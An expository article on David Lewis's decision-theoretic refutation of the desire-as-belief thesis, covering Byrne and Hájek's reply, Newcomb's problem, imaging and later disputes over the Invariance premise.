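# Byrne and Hájek on Lewis's refutation of desire as belief

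## Belief, desire and Lewis's case against equating them

Desire as belief is the thesis, in the philosophy of mind and decision theory, that a rational agent wants a thing to exactly the degree that it believes the thing to be good. The American philosopher David Lewis gave the thesis its name and mathematical form, then argued in two papers in the journal *Mind*, in 1988 and 1996, that it is false. He used the Bayesian account of how rational people revise their opinions to show that an agent whose desires match its beliefs about goodness can lose that match simply by learning something. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek replied in *Mind* in 1997, strengthening one of Lewis's results and then describing three ways an opponent might escape it. Philosophers have continued to argue over the premises.

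Behind all this lies an older quarrel, about whether reason alone can get anyone to do anything.

### The Humean theory and its opponents

David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". Lewis, in *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), takes "reason" to mean the faculty that regulates belief, and "passions" to mean desires of every kind, including calm ones. On that reading, Hume's point is that our actions serve our desires according to our beliefs. The modern version is called the Humean theory of motivation. It holds that beliefs alone never move us to act, and that action always also requires a desire distinct from any belief. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, adds that reasoning can change our desires only if some desire is already among its premises. He points out that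 if reasoning could produce desires without starting from one, reason would look more like the master than the slave.

Lewis's first paper on the subject, *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), opens with a case that seems to count against Hume. Your department must hire one of two candidates. Neiss is an old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite, but a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane, because you believe that Meane's getting the job would, all things considered, be good. The anti-Humean says that a belief about the good moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that your wish to have Neiss down the corridor is a warm desire and your wish to hire the best candidate is a cold one, but "nobody ever said that only the warm desires can move us".

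The reply works, but if anything that moves a person counts as a desire, however cold, then the Humean theory is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Sinhababu answers this worry by listing other marks of desire. We feel pleasure when the thing we want becomes more likely, and our attention drifts towards it. Someone less sympathetic to Hume could instead conclude that the cold desire to see Meane hired *is* the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Philosophers call a state that is both a belief and a desire a "besire", a term that Engel (2015), in *Une croyance nommée désir*, traces to J. E. J. Altham. Anti-Humeanism is the view that some beliefs, typically about what is good, are desires or necessarily bring desires with them. Lewis treated those two formulations as equivalent.

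Engel sets out an everyday reason Humeans have for keeping belief and desire apart. A person who finds out that a belief is false drops it, but a person who finds out that something they want has not happened may go on wanting it. Lewis's proof in effect makes this difference in how belief and desire respond to news exact.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith pointed out that three attractive claims cannot all be true: moral judgements are beliefs, moral judgements motivate by themselves, and no belief motivates by itself. Anti-Humeans reject the third and keep the first two. If Lewis has shown that the most natural way of rejecting the third is incoherent, people who think there are moral facts have a problem, which Graham Oddie thought was massive.

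### Measuring belief and desire

Lewis measures belief by credence, written P. An agent's credence in a proposition is the agent's degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1, and credences obey the laws of probability. The agent's credence in X given E is how confident the agent is of X on the supposition that E is true. It equals the agent's credence in X and E together divided by the agent's credence in E.

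When you learn for certain that E, and learn nothing else, the Bayesian rule of conditionalisation applies: your new credence in X should equal your old credence in X given E. In effect you strike out every possibility in which E is false and scale up the rest, keeping their proportions. Experience is often less decisive. You might overhear half a sentence through the meeting-room door that leaves you 80% confident, rather than certain, that Meane has won. For such cases Richard Jeffrey devised a more general rule, Jeffrey conditionalisation. Take a set of alternatives E₁, E₂ and so on, of which exactly one is true, and let experience change your credences in them. Then

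new P(X) = P(X given E₁) · new P(E₁) + P(X given E₂) · new P(E₂) + …

The experience settles how likely the alternatives are, and your opinions about what follows from each of them stay as they were.

Jeffrey also supplied the measure of desire. The desirability of A, written V(A), is an average over the ways in which A could be true:

V(A) = Σ P(w given A) · u(w)

Here each w is a complete possibility, settling everything the agent cares about, and u(w) is how much the agent values it. Suppose you think Meane, once hired, would be three times as likely to settle in as to cause misery, and you value those outcomes at 0.8 and 0.2. The desirability of hiring Meane is then ¾ · 0.8 + ¼ · 0.2 = 0.65. On the usual interpretation, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested to Jeffrey, V measures news value, or how welcome it would be to hear that A is true.

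Lewis thought that people should choose their actions by causal expected utility, which depends on what an action would bring about, rather than by V. But he held that V was adequate as a measure of how desirable a state of affairs is, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief*. Winning a million dollars, for example, is highly desirable whether or not you can do anything about it.

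### The desire-as-belief thesis

For any proposition A, let Å (Lewis pronounced it "A-halo") be the proposition that A is good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that for every A and every rational agent,

V(A) = P(Å).

Hájek and Pettit insist on spelling out the quantifiers because their order matters. The thesis is that for every proposition A there is one proposition Å such that, for every rational combination of credences and values, V(A) = P(Å). Since Å is specified before the credences and values, it has to stay the same across agents and across changes in an agent's opinions. If the order were reversed, each state of mind could have its own Å. Almost any agent would then satisfy the equation, because we would only need to find some proposition in which the agent's credence happened to equal V(A).

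To simplify, Lewis assumes a scale on which values, like credences, lie between 0 and 1, though values need not. He also treats goodness as all-or-nothing, although he extended the 1988 result to goodness that comes in degrees. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, regards the all-or-nothing version as a harmless simplification.

It is less clear than Lewis supposed that the thesis is anti-Humean. It concerns only rational agents, and a Humean can grant that rationality requires anyone with certain beliefs to have certain desires, provided that the beliefs and desires remain separate states, so that a weak-willed person can have the beliefs without the desires. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, conclude that the thesis is not anti-Humean. Hájek and Pettit side with Lewis, because they read Hume as denying even rationally required connections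 between beliefs and desires. The dispute is partly over a label, but Bradley and Stefánsson do establish that the thesis can appeal to people who are not anti-Humeans. Someone who thinks that "good" just means "would satisfy my considered desires" can also read Å that way and find the equation attractive, and Lewis's proof, if sound, refutes this version of the thesis too.

### The proof of 1996

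Suppose that the thesis is true and that a rational agent learns A. Write P′ and V′ for its credences and desirabilities afterwards.

1. The thesis holds before the agent learns A, so V(A) = P(Å).
2. It holds afterwards as well, so V′(A) = P′(Å). By conditionalisation P′(Å) is the old P(Å given A), hence V′(A) = P(Å given A).
3. Learning that A is true does not change the desirability of A: V′(A) = V(A). The literature calls this premise Invariance.
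4. Putting these together, P(Å given A) = P(Å). This consequence goes by the name of Independence.

Invariance may look like the suspicious step, since people do seem to lose interest in things once they have them. Within Jeffrey's formula, though, it takes only a line of algebra, which Williams writes out. The weights in V(A) are the credences P(w given A). They already suppose that A is true, so when the agent goes on to learn A, supposing it a second time makes no difference and every weight stays where it was. The values u(w) of complete possibilities stay fixed too, by assumption. If neither the weights nor the values change, the average does not change. (Lewis also defended the assumption about values on philosophical grounds, and critics have attacked it.)

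Independence is an odd requirement. If your colleagues are reasonably competent, hearing that they have chosen Meane should make you more confident that choosing Meane was good. Under Independence, however, a rational agent's confidence that A is good may never depend on whether A is true. A determined defender of the thesis could accept this oddity and say that facts and values are unconnected in a rational mind. Lewis therefore also shows that even an agent who satisfies Independence cannot count on satisfying it for long.

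Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and Å the proposition that this would be good. You have no idea whether either is true, and you give each of the four combinations a credence of ¼. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose you value Meane's getting the job at 1 if it is good and at 0 if it is not. Your credence in Å is ½. Half of your credence in A is on outcomes worth 1 and half on outcomes worth 0, so V(A) is also ½. Both the thesis and Independence hold here.

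Now a well-informed colleague tells you, "If they turned Meane down, they turned down someone it would have been good to hire." If this rules out only the combination in which Meane fails to get the job and hiring Meane would not have been good, you have learned "A or Å". The three remaining combinations were equally likely before, so each now has probability ⅓.

| | At the start | After learning "A or Å" | After learning "not both A and Å" |
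|---|---|---|---|
| A true, Å true | ¼ | ⅓ | 0 |
| A true, Å false | ¼ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| A false, Å true | ¼ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| A false, Å false | ¼ | 0 | ⅓ |
| **Credence in Å** | ½ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| **Desirability of A** | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Your credence that it would be good to hire Meane has risen to ⅔, but the desirability of hiring Meane is still ½. This is because V(A) depends only on how things stand within A, and the colleague's remark changed nothing there. So after a single piece of information, your belief and desire no longer match, though you made no mistake. The last column shows the effect of the opposite sort of news, which Bradley and List (2009) use in their version of the proof in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. Learning that A and Å are not both true reduces the desirability of A to zero but leaves your credence that A is good at ⅓.

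The result does not require an even split. Although Campbell (2017) rejects the proof as a whole, he describes the general case in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*. Learning "A or Å" removes one region from the space of possibilities and enlarges the others. The region where Å is true grows, while the share of A that overlaps with Å does not. This happens whenever all four combinations of truth values for A and Å start with positive credence, as they do if Independence holds and the agent is uncertain about both A and Å.

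An anti-Humean also can't retreat to the claim that desire and belief match roughly. Hájek and Pettit note that the gaps can be dramatic, and a bad case is easy to construct. Suppose you have a credence of 0.01 in A and 0.1 in Å, the proposition that A is good, and the two are independent, so that V(A) is also 0.1. After you learn "A or Å", your credence in Å rises to about 0.92, but V(A) is still 0.1.

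### The proof of 1988

Lewis's original argument reaches the same conclusion less directly, and he later called it "needlessly complicated". It uses Jeffrey conditionalisation, and he illustrated it with Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Pirates of Penzance*. As Engel retells it, the pirates' apprentice Frederic discovers that General Stanley, who has been escaping the pirates' anger by posing as an orphan, is not an orphan. Let E be this fact about Stanley, and A the proposition that the pirates will soon be angry with him. The discovery makes Frederic more confident of A, since the pirates are bound to find out, and more confident that their anger would be good, since Stanley deserves it. Being a moral young man, Frederic also wants their anger more than he did before.

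So far the thesis seems to be doing well. But let Frederic become more confident of E by degrees, and call his credence in it x. By Jeffrey's rule,

new P(Å) = x · P(Å given E) + (1 − x) · P(Å given not-E),

which is a linear function of x: its graph is a straight line. Desirability behaves differently. Since V(A) is an average over the possibilities within A, we have to divide by the new credence in A, and that credence also depends on x:

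new V(A) = [x · P(A given E) · V(A and E) + (1 − x) · P(A given not-E) · V(A and not-E)] ÷ [x · P(A given E) + (1 − x) · P(A given not-E)]

This is one linear function divided by another, so its graph is normally a curve. The line and the curve can coincide everywhere only if E is no evidence for or against A, which makes the divisor constant, or if E makes no difference to how good A would be, which makes both graphs flat. Frederic's discovery, like many discoveries, is evidence about A and also affects how good A would be, so neither exception applies.

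Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Suppose Frederic's credence that the pirates will be angry is 0.9 if Stanley is not an orphan and 0.1 if he is. Suppose also that his credence that their anger would be good and the desirability of that anger are both 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The thesis then holds whenever Frederic is certain whether Stanley is an orphan. When he is undecided, with x at ½, his credence that the anger would be good is 0.5, but its desirability is 0.74. The two differ because the pirates' anger would be evidence that Stanley had lied. To work out how desirable the anger would be, Frederic has to suppose that it happens, and on that supposition he is 90% sure that Stanley lied.

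Bradley and Stefánsson observe that Lewis needed Invariance in this proof only for maximally specific propositions (the complete possibilities w), not for every proposition A.

### Why Lewis gives up the thesis

Lewis showed that an agent cannot always satisfy the thesis and always revise its credences by the Bayesian rules, at least while the values of complete possibilities stay fixed. He concluded that the thesis, rather than the rules, had to be given up, and most of his readers have agreed. Hájek and Pettit describe keeping the thesis as a kind of paralysis, because an agent committed to it could not change its mind in the normal way at all.

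In the Meane case, suppose that after hearing the colleague's remark you keep Independence, even if that means breaking the updating rule. You now give no credence to the combination in which A and Å are both false. But if A and Å are independent, your credence in that combination is your credence that A is false multiplied by your credence that Å is false. The product can be zero only if one of the two factors is. You would have to become certain that Meane has got the job, or certain that hiring Meane would be good, though the remark supports neither certainty. Under conditionalisation, you only rule out what you have learned to be false and leave the other odds alone. It would take a very strong argument for the thesis to justify giving up conditionalisation to keep Independence.

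One could try to avoid the choice by denying that a rational agent can learn "A or Å" without learning anything else about what is good. Williams thinks this is the natural way to resist Lewis's argument. Lewis took it for granted that any proposition with positive credence could be the agent's total new evidence.

Lewis was more cautious about what the result meant for Hume. In 1988 he promised only to uphold Humeanism "against one sort of opponent", the sort who equates degrees of desire with degrees of belief in a fixed proposition about the good. Other opposing views remain, and in 1996 he described one without trying to refute it. On this view, which he called desire by necessity, a single standard of objective goodness settles what every rational agent wants, given the agent's credences.

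## Byrne and Hájek's assessment of the proof

Lewis worked within Jeffrey's decision theory and the standard Bayesian rules for changing one's mind. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) asked whether they could strengthen his case against desire as belief by trying it under rival theories and rules. They succeeded to some extent, proving a stronger version of the 1996 result. Hájek and Pettit list Byrne and Hájek's work among several negative results that relax or modify Lewis's assumptions, but they point out that all of these results still take Å to be the same proposition before and after the agent changes its mind. Someone who lets Å vary with the agent's state of mind can therefore evade the stronger version too.

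Byrne and Hájek then argue that an anti-Humean can respond to Lewis's proof in other ways. The anti-Humean could measure desire by causal expected utility, say that Lewis refuted the thesis only for hyper-idealised agents, or deny that decision theory can express anti-Humeanism at all. The causal proposal offers the anti-Humean the most, because it would keep the equation between desire and belief even for perfectly rational agents.

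### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem you face two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box, and otherwise left it empty. You have not made up your mind, and your credence that the opaque box holds the million is ½.

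Evidential decision theorists tell you to maximise V. If you two-box, the predictor probably foresaw it, so

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 · $1,001,000 + 0.99 · $1,000 = $11,000,

while V(one-boxing) is $990,000. Causal decision theorists object that nothing you do now can alter what the predictor did yesterday. They keep your credence in the million at ½ whichever option they are evaluating:

U(two-boxing) = ½ · $1,001,000 + ½ · $1,000 = $501,000.

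U(one-boxing) is $500,000. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more.

Suppose you learn that you are going to two-box. Your credence that the million is there drops to 0.01. V(two-boxing) remains $11,000, because it was already calculated on the assumption that you two-box, but U(two-boxing) falls from $501,000 to $11,000. Invariance, the premise that learning A doesn't change the desirability of A, is therefore false if U measures desirability. Without Invariance, Lewis can't derive Independence or complete his proof.

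In this example the thesis is true. If we ignore the $1,000, assign value 1 to getting the million and 0 to getting nothing, and call two-boxing good when it would make you a millionaire, then Å is the proposition that the million is in the box. U(two-boxing) equals your credence in that proposition before you learn what you will do, and the two would remain equal after you learned this or anything else about the boxes. This doesn't require two-boxing to be irrelevant to Å, since learning that you will two-box makes you nearly certain that the million is not in the box.

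### Good news and good choices

Lewis had not overlooked this option, since he helped to found causal decision theory. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, quotes the parenthesis in which Lewis dismissed it. Lewis imagines an action that would serve your ends but would also be your only evidence that some dreadful misfortune is predestined for you. He says you should perform it, because your destiny is outside your control, but you don't desire it, because "you want good news, not bad". Williams adds a case that favours Lewis. If you woke up the day after facing Newcomb's boxes and had forgotten what you chose, you would probably hope that you had taken only one.

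Byrne and Hájek object to separating desirability from choiceworthiness in this way. Williams sees why they object, because you would desire, all things considered, to take one box, and it would be entirely in your power to do so, yet it would be rational to take both. He thinks this is a real problem for causal decision theorists, who must give up either a plausible link between desire and choice or a plausible judgement about what to hope for. Williams takes a compromise from Etlin (2008), who argues that causal decision theorists can state the view that desires align with beliefs about goodness. The compromise is that "desire" is perhaps ambiguous, so that we want to one-box in the sense of hoping and want to two-box in the sense that matters for action.

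Collins suspects that the ordinary concept of desire doesn't settle the matter, given how sharply intelligent people disagree about Newcomb's problem. He also argues from Lewis's own view of decision theory as a systematic statement of platitudes about belief, desire and choice. It is not a platitude that to desire something is to regard it as good news rather than as a good choice, and if this is a technical refinement, an a priori refutation of anti-Humeanism shouldn't depend on it.

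V describes some desires better than U does. A farmer in a drought may want the barometer to fall, though she has no motive to move the needle herself. But the Humean theory is a theory of motivation, and what the farmer is motivated to do depends on what she thinks her actions would bring about. If beliefs about goodness always matched U, an anti-Humean would have a belief to go with every motive for action, and could concede that these beliefs don't match V. Byrne and Hájek therefore seem to have the stronger argument here. This leaves open whether the match with U can hold outside Newcomb's problem, and a later counterexample about drowning friends counts against both the simple causal thesis and Lewis's version.

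### The contradiction returns

Williams argues that moving to causal decision theory doesn't help. He begins with a general form of U. Write P(X under A) for the agent's credence in X on the supposition that A were so, contrary to fact if need be. This can differ a great deal from P(X given A). If Oswald in fact didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did, but if Oswald *hadn't* shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. Causal expected utility is then

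U(A) = Σ P(w under A) · u(w).

Learning A can change these weights, as it did in Newcomb's problem. Williams therefore looks at a different change of mind. He compares the agent with a second agent, whose actual credences are the ones the first has under the supposition of A. Supposing A a second time makes no difference, so U(A) is the same for both. If the thesis holds for both of them, it follows that

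P(Å under A) = P(Å).

This is a causal counterpart of Independence, and it seems at first much easier to accept. The department's choice of Meane may be evidence that Meane was worth hiring, but it presumably didn't make Meane worth hiring. To derive a contradiction, Williams has to say more about how this kind of supposition works, and causal decision theorists have given more than one account of it.

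One account calculates P(X under A) from chances, which are objective probabilities such as a fair coin's ½ chance of landing heads. It averages the possible values of the chance of X given A, weighting each by your credence that it is the true one. If an agent knows all the chances, its credence in Å is the chance of Å, and its credence in Å under A is the chance of Å given A, so the thesis requires these two chances to be equal. Williams then conditionalises the original chances on "A or Å". As in the Meane example, this raises the chance of Å but leaves the chance of Å given A unchanged. An agent who knew these new chances could not satisfy the thesis.

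Another account of P(X under A) uses causal hypotheses, each of which specifies how outcomes depend on what you do. You work out the probability of X given A within each hypothesis, then average the results, weighted by your credence in each hypothesis. If you are certain of one hypothesis, P(X under A) is just P(X given A), so U is the same as V, and Lewis's original contradiction returns if you learn "A or Å".

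Nothing went wrong in Newcomb's problem because each causal hypothesis there, that the million is in the box or that it isn't, settles what two-boxing would get you. Anyone certain of one of them is also certain whether Å is true, and the proof requires uncertainty about Å. The trouble starts when the hypotheses leave something to chance, as they do in most real decisions. Suppose that Meane, if hired, has a ¾ chance of settling in, which you value at 1, and otherwise will cause misery, which you value at 0. If you know this and every other relevant causal fact, U(hiring Meane) is ¾. By the thesis, you must then be ¾ confident that hiring Meane would be good. So you are still uncertain about Å, as the proof requires, even though you know all the relevant causal facts.

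Williams's argument relies on the assumption he finds weakest in Lewis's, that an agent could learn exactly "A or Å" (or, in the version with chances, that the chances could take the corresponding form). He has shown that on these two accounts the causal thesis is no more defensible than the original, but someone who rejects the assumption can keep either thesis.

### Imaging

The thesis survives on a third account of supposition, called imaging. Collins explains imaging with a picture from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. The points on a table top represent possible worlds, and mud is spread over them so that its thickness at each point shows your credence in that world. To conditionalise on A, you wipe away all the mud outside the region where A is true. To image on A, you slide the mud at each point outside the region to the nearest point inside it, which represents the most similar world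 in which A is true. In Newcomb's problem, the most similar world in which you two-box is one where the opaque box has the same contents.

| | Credence at the start | Conditionalised on two-boxing | Imaged on two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| One box, no million | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, no million | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
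| **Value of two-boxing** | | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Let G be the proposition that things are good, and read Å as "if A were so, G would be so", which is true at exactly those worlds whose nearest A-world is a G-world. Collins proves the thesis by assigning value 1 to the G-worlds and 0 to all others. U(A) is then the probability of G after imaging on A. All of that probability came from worlds whose nearest A-world is a G-world, and those are the worlds where Å is true. Hence U(A) = P(Å), whatever your initial credences. The causal counterpart of Independence also follows, as Williams confirms, because if you suppose A and then ask what would be so if A were so, you are asking the original question again.

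Collins concludes that it is rational to revise beliefs by conditionalising when we learn something and by imaging when we merely suppose it. An anti-Humean who accepts this can hold the desire-as-belief thesis and still conditionalise when learning, a combination Lewis thought impossible. But Collins defines G from the agent's own values. If Å is to be the same proposition for everyone, as Lewis's formulation of the thesis requires, all rational agents must value complete possibilities alike. A believer in objective goodness may welcome that consequence, but the mathematics is not evidence for it.

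Williams accepts that the imaging version is consistent but rejects it as a guide to action. In his example, the devil offers you a game. If you play, you flip a fair coin many times. You go to hell if every flip lands heads, and otherwise you get two smarties. If you refuse, you get one smartie. Say there are thirty flips, so the chance of all heads is about one in a billion, and hell is as bad as losing ten billion smarties. Weighted by the chances, playing is worth about −7 smarties, so you should refuse. But on some leading theories of counterfactuals, including Lewis's and Williams's own, if the coin is never flipped, it may be true that it wouldn't have landed heads every time. If you are sure you won't play, you can then be certain that playing would get you two smarties. Imaging gives hell no weight, so it implies that you should play. Williams also cites cases from John Hawthorne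 in which the outcome that imaging ignores is more likely than not.

The advice to play is for someone who is sure that she won't. If she thinks she might, some of her credence is already on worlds where she plays and loses, and imaging leaves it there. On the figures above, imaging implies that she should refuse once her credence that she will play exceeds about 11%. This is hardly a defence of imaging, since the chance of hell is the same however likely she thinks she is to play.

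We might try to rescue imaging with a theory of counterfactuals on which your credence in "if I played, I would go to hell" always equals your estimate of the chance of hell given that you play. Imaging would then lead to sensible choices, but it would agree with the chance account, for which Williams has already derived a contradiction. Wherever the two disagree, somebody can design a game like the devil's to exploit the difference. Lewis and the decision theorist James Joyce prefer a more flexible kind of imaging, which can spread one world's probability over several A-worlds. That could give hell its proper weight, but a single world may then send some of its probability to G and some elsewhere. No set of worlds then supplies exactly the probability that ends up on G, so Collins's proof fails.

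A defender might also use imaging only to measure desire, and use the chances to evaluate choices. She would then desire to play the devil's game but rationally decline. This brings back the gap between desire and choice that Byrne and Hájek objected to, so Williams's objection succeeds against anyone who turned to causal decision theory to close that gap. The objection doesn't affect the causal thesis for choices in which nothing depends on chance.

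Byrne and Hájek also discuss using imaging inside evidential decision theory, with "if A is so" in place of "if A were so". This would also make the thesis consistent. Williams presumes that few people found it a decent response because conditional credence seemed clearly the right tool, and he thinks the same of chances in the causal case.

### Idealised agents

If the anti-Humean gives up on the causal measure, they might object instead that Lewis's proof concerns beings too unlike us to matter. A Bayesian agent has an exact credence in every proposition, however complicated, never misses a logical consequence, and revises its opinions without error. Nobody on a hiring committee is like that, so a theorem about ideal reasoners may seem to tell us little about what moves an ordinary person to vote for Meane.

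But Lewis's contradiction depends on very little of this idealisation. In the Meane example, you had opinions about only four possibilities and heard one remark. Appealing to vague attitudes doesn't obviously help either, because, as Hájek and Pettit note, some of the later negative results apply to versions of the thesis without numbers. Saying that desire is merely proportional to belief doesn't help, because the same steps would lead to Independence if, for example, desirability were always half the credence in Å.

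The proposal is also somewhat backwards. Anti-Humeans usually treat the weak-willed person, who believes that something is good but doesn't want it, as less than fully rational. So they need belief and desire to fit together better as people become more rational. If only limited reasoners can keep the two in line, the match looks like a by-product of their limits. Williams reports a related concern of Oddie's. Even people who deny that beliefs must motivate may admire someone who wants things exactly as much as she believes them to be good, and they should be troubled if a perfect reasoner couldn't meet that ideal.

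The thesis could be weakened to say that in ordinary people, desirability and credence in goodness roughly agree most of the time. Psychologists could test that claim, but a Humean could accept it because it doesn't imply a necessary connection. To recover a claim that Humeans must deny, the anti-Humean would have to describe agents who are rational enough for the thesis to bind them but not rational enough for the proof to apply, and it is hard to see what degree of rationality that would be.

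### What decision theory can express

The most radical response is that no equation between V and P could capture anti-Humeanism. There is much to be said for this. As Williams explains, decision theory describes a role for beliefs and a role for desires, but it doesn't specify which mental states play them. Two equal numbers might belong to one state that is both a belief and a desire, or to two separate states. Hájek and Pettit mention a further problem. The numbers are partly arbitrary, because different pairs of credences and desirabilities can represent the same agent equally well, and the equation may hold for one pair and fail for another. They compare the equation to the claim that water freezes at 0 degrees, whose truth depends on the choice of scale. It would be strange if the truth about human motivation depended on such a choice.

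Even the phrase "the extent to which you believe it would be good" is unclear. Collins points out that someone who asks to what extent you believe that tighter money would hurt the stock market may want to know how large you think the damage would be, how confident you are that there would be any, or what damage you expect on average. An anti-Humean could equate desire with belief about goodness in any of these ways. Collins shows that one of them fails even if your beliefs never change. On that version, desiring A to degree x means being certain that A is good to degree x. If you are evenly divided between thinking that hiring Meane is good to degree 0.9 and to degree 0.1, your desire should be the average, 0.5. You would then have to be certain that its goodness is 0.5, which you have already ruled out.

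Equating desire with the average works much better. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, defends the view that a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness. He argues that this view is consistent with decision theory, that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it, and that neither side need accept Lewis's thesis. So decision theory can express a link between desire and goodness. But if both sides can accept that link, it does not capture their disagreement, which gives some support to Byrne and Hájek's suggestion.

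As a result, the anti-Humean loses the use of decision theory. Williams thinks this would be bad for everybody, because decision theorists would also lose the chance to study agents of the kind anti-Humeans describe. Broome's formula is still available, but Williams notes that it requires only judgements about complete outcomes to motivate, and an anti-Humean will want to say that believing it good to give this money to charity can motivate too. Someone who abandons the formal framework can still say that some beliefs about the good move people without help from a separate desire. But suppose you are 70% confident that hiring Meane would be good and 60% confident that hiring Neiss would be. A Humean can calculate how much you should want each by putting your values and credences into the formula for V or U, while this anti-Humean has yet to offer a rule.

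## Later disputes over the proof's premises

An anti-Humean who wants to keep decision theory, including its rule for how much to want things, has to find something wrong with Lewis's premises. Much of the later work concerns Invariance, the premise that learning A does not change the desirability of A.

### Invariance

Lewis argued that if Invariance fails for A, it must fail for at least one of the complete possibilities in which A is true. A complete possibility settles what is good as well as the ordinary facts. If it settled only the ordinary facts, your estimate of how good it would be might well change as you changed your mind about what is good. But to value a complete possibility, Lewis wrote, "we just follow the built-in hypothesis" about what is good. His example was a world where pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. He said he had to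 value this world highly. His opinion that pain is no good made him almost certain that the world was not actual, but did not affect how highly he valued it.

Bradley and Stefánsson object that a possibility of this kind would have to refer to itself. A possibility that settles everything about goodness also settles whether it is good that pain is good, and so on, until it includes a claim about its own goodness. Someone can believe that some things are good without believing in propositions like that.

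Lewis could rely on a weaker premise, however. A complete possibility could consist of all the ordinary facts plus a standard for grading them, and its value would be the grade that the standard gives those facts. The standard doesn't have to grade itself, and your opinion about which standard is correct doesn't affect the grade.

Bradley and List use an example to argue that such values might change. If you are poor at the 100 metres but good at the high jump, you may prefer worlds in which athletic merit depends mostly on jumping. If you then learn that you will run well, you may instead prefer worlds in which it depends mostly on running. But this preference is between standards, each valued by averaging over the performances you think likely. A complete world specifies both your performance and the standard, and nothing in the example changes the value of any such world.

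Bradley and Stefánsson's other objection comes from Jeffrey's theory. Let T be a tautology, such as "Meane gets the job or doesn't". Since desirability is an average,

V(T) = P(A) · V(A) + P(not-A) · V(not-A).

Jeffrey gave T a constant desirability, conventionally zero, because a tautology is never news. As you become certain of A, the second term disappears and V(A) approaches zero. Suppose you are 99.9% confident of surviving the day, and surviving is 100 units better than dying. The news that you will survive is then worth only 0.1, falling to zero once you are certain of it, while the news that you won't is worth −99.9. Bradley and Stefánsson find this natural, since nobody would pay to bring about what has already happened. They quote Socrates in Plato's *Symposium*, who says we desire only what we do not have.

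Joyce disagrees. He thinks it more plausible, and more useful in decision theory, to allow things we know or suppose to be true to have nonzero desirability. Someone whose friend has recovered from a dangerous operation no longer hopes for the recovery, but she still values it. If everything she knows has a desirability of zero, the recovery is no more desirable to her than any trivial fact she knows.

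Much of this dispute is about where to put zero on the desirability scale. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the ranking of worlds from better to worse can stay fixed while the numbers change. They also say that the simple desire-as-belief thesis requires a particular scale, running from the certainly bad to the certainly good. On that scale, a tautology's desirability is the average value of everything you think might happen, so it rises with good news and falls with bad. Invariance therefore holds on the scale that the thesis needs.

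Rejecting Invariance in this way wouldn't save the thesis. Suppose anything you are certain of has the same desirability, c. If you learn that Meane has got the job and that this is good, your credence in Å is 1, so by the thesis c is 1. If you learn instead that Meane has got the job and that this is not good, c is 0, which contradicts the first result. To avoid the contradiction, a defender has to let Å be a different proposition in the two cases, and Bradley and Stefánsson do conclude that propositions about goodness must change their content as we learn.

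### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List show that Independence can survive learning if we separate facts from values. They treat each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state. Someone who doesn't know the correct ethical theory can take many combinations seriously, even if, as many philosophers think, the facts determine what is good and the two can't really vary separately. Bradley and List suppose that an agent's credence in a world is her credence in its factual state multiplied by her credence in its evaluative state, so purely factual news never changes her opinions about value.

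Suppose your credence is 0.3 that Meane will be hired and settle in, 0.1 that Meane will be hired and cause misery, and 0.6 that Meane won't be hired. You are also 0.4 confident that only philosophy matters, in which case hiring Meane is good either way. Otherwise misery matters too, and hiring Meane is good only if Meane settles in. So you are certain that it would be good if Meane were hired and settled in, and 0.4 confident that it would be good if Meane were hired and caused misery. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, these outcomes therefore have desirabilities of 1 and 0.4. Both numbers stay the same if you learn that Meane has been hired, or that misery has followed. For fully specific factual propositions like these, the thesis, Invariance and conditionalisation are compatible.

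This makes Independence less odd than it first seemed. The department's choice can still be evidence that Meane is a good philosopher, because that is a factual matter, but it can't be evidence about how much philosophy matters. This restriction is serious. Hearing that a wise friend thinks kindness matters couldn't make you more confident that it does, because what your friend thinks is also a fact.

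The construction doesn't extend to coarser propositions, such as that Meane is hired. Suppose you think that Meane, if hired, has a ¾ chance of settling in, which has desirability 1, and a ¼ chance of being miserable, which has desirability 0.4. The desirability of Meane's being hired is then ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 0.4 = 0.85. If you come to think the two outcomes are equally likely, it falls to 0.7. No belief purely about values can change to match, because factual news doesn't affect such beliefs.

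We might try treating Å, the claim that it would be good to hire Meane, as partly about the facts. But suppose you learn that Meane won't both be hired and cause misery. Hiring Meane could then only turn out well, so its desirability rises to 1, and by the thesis you become certain of Å. This is possible only if you already gave no credence to worlds where Meane isn't hired and Å is false. Suppose instead you learn that Meane won't both be hired and settle in. The desirability of hiring Meane would fall to 0.4, and by the thesis your credence in Å should too. But you would still have six times as much credence in Meane's not being hired as in Meane's being hired and causing misery, so your credence in Å would be at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

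The thesis therefore fails for coarse propositions even if people learn only plain facts. Denying that anyone could learn "A or Å" and nothing more is not enough to defend it. A defender would have to say, as Williams is inclined to, that learning a fact may change our views about goodness, which would mean giving up Bradley and List's separation.

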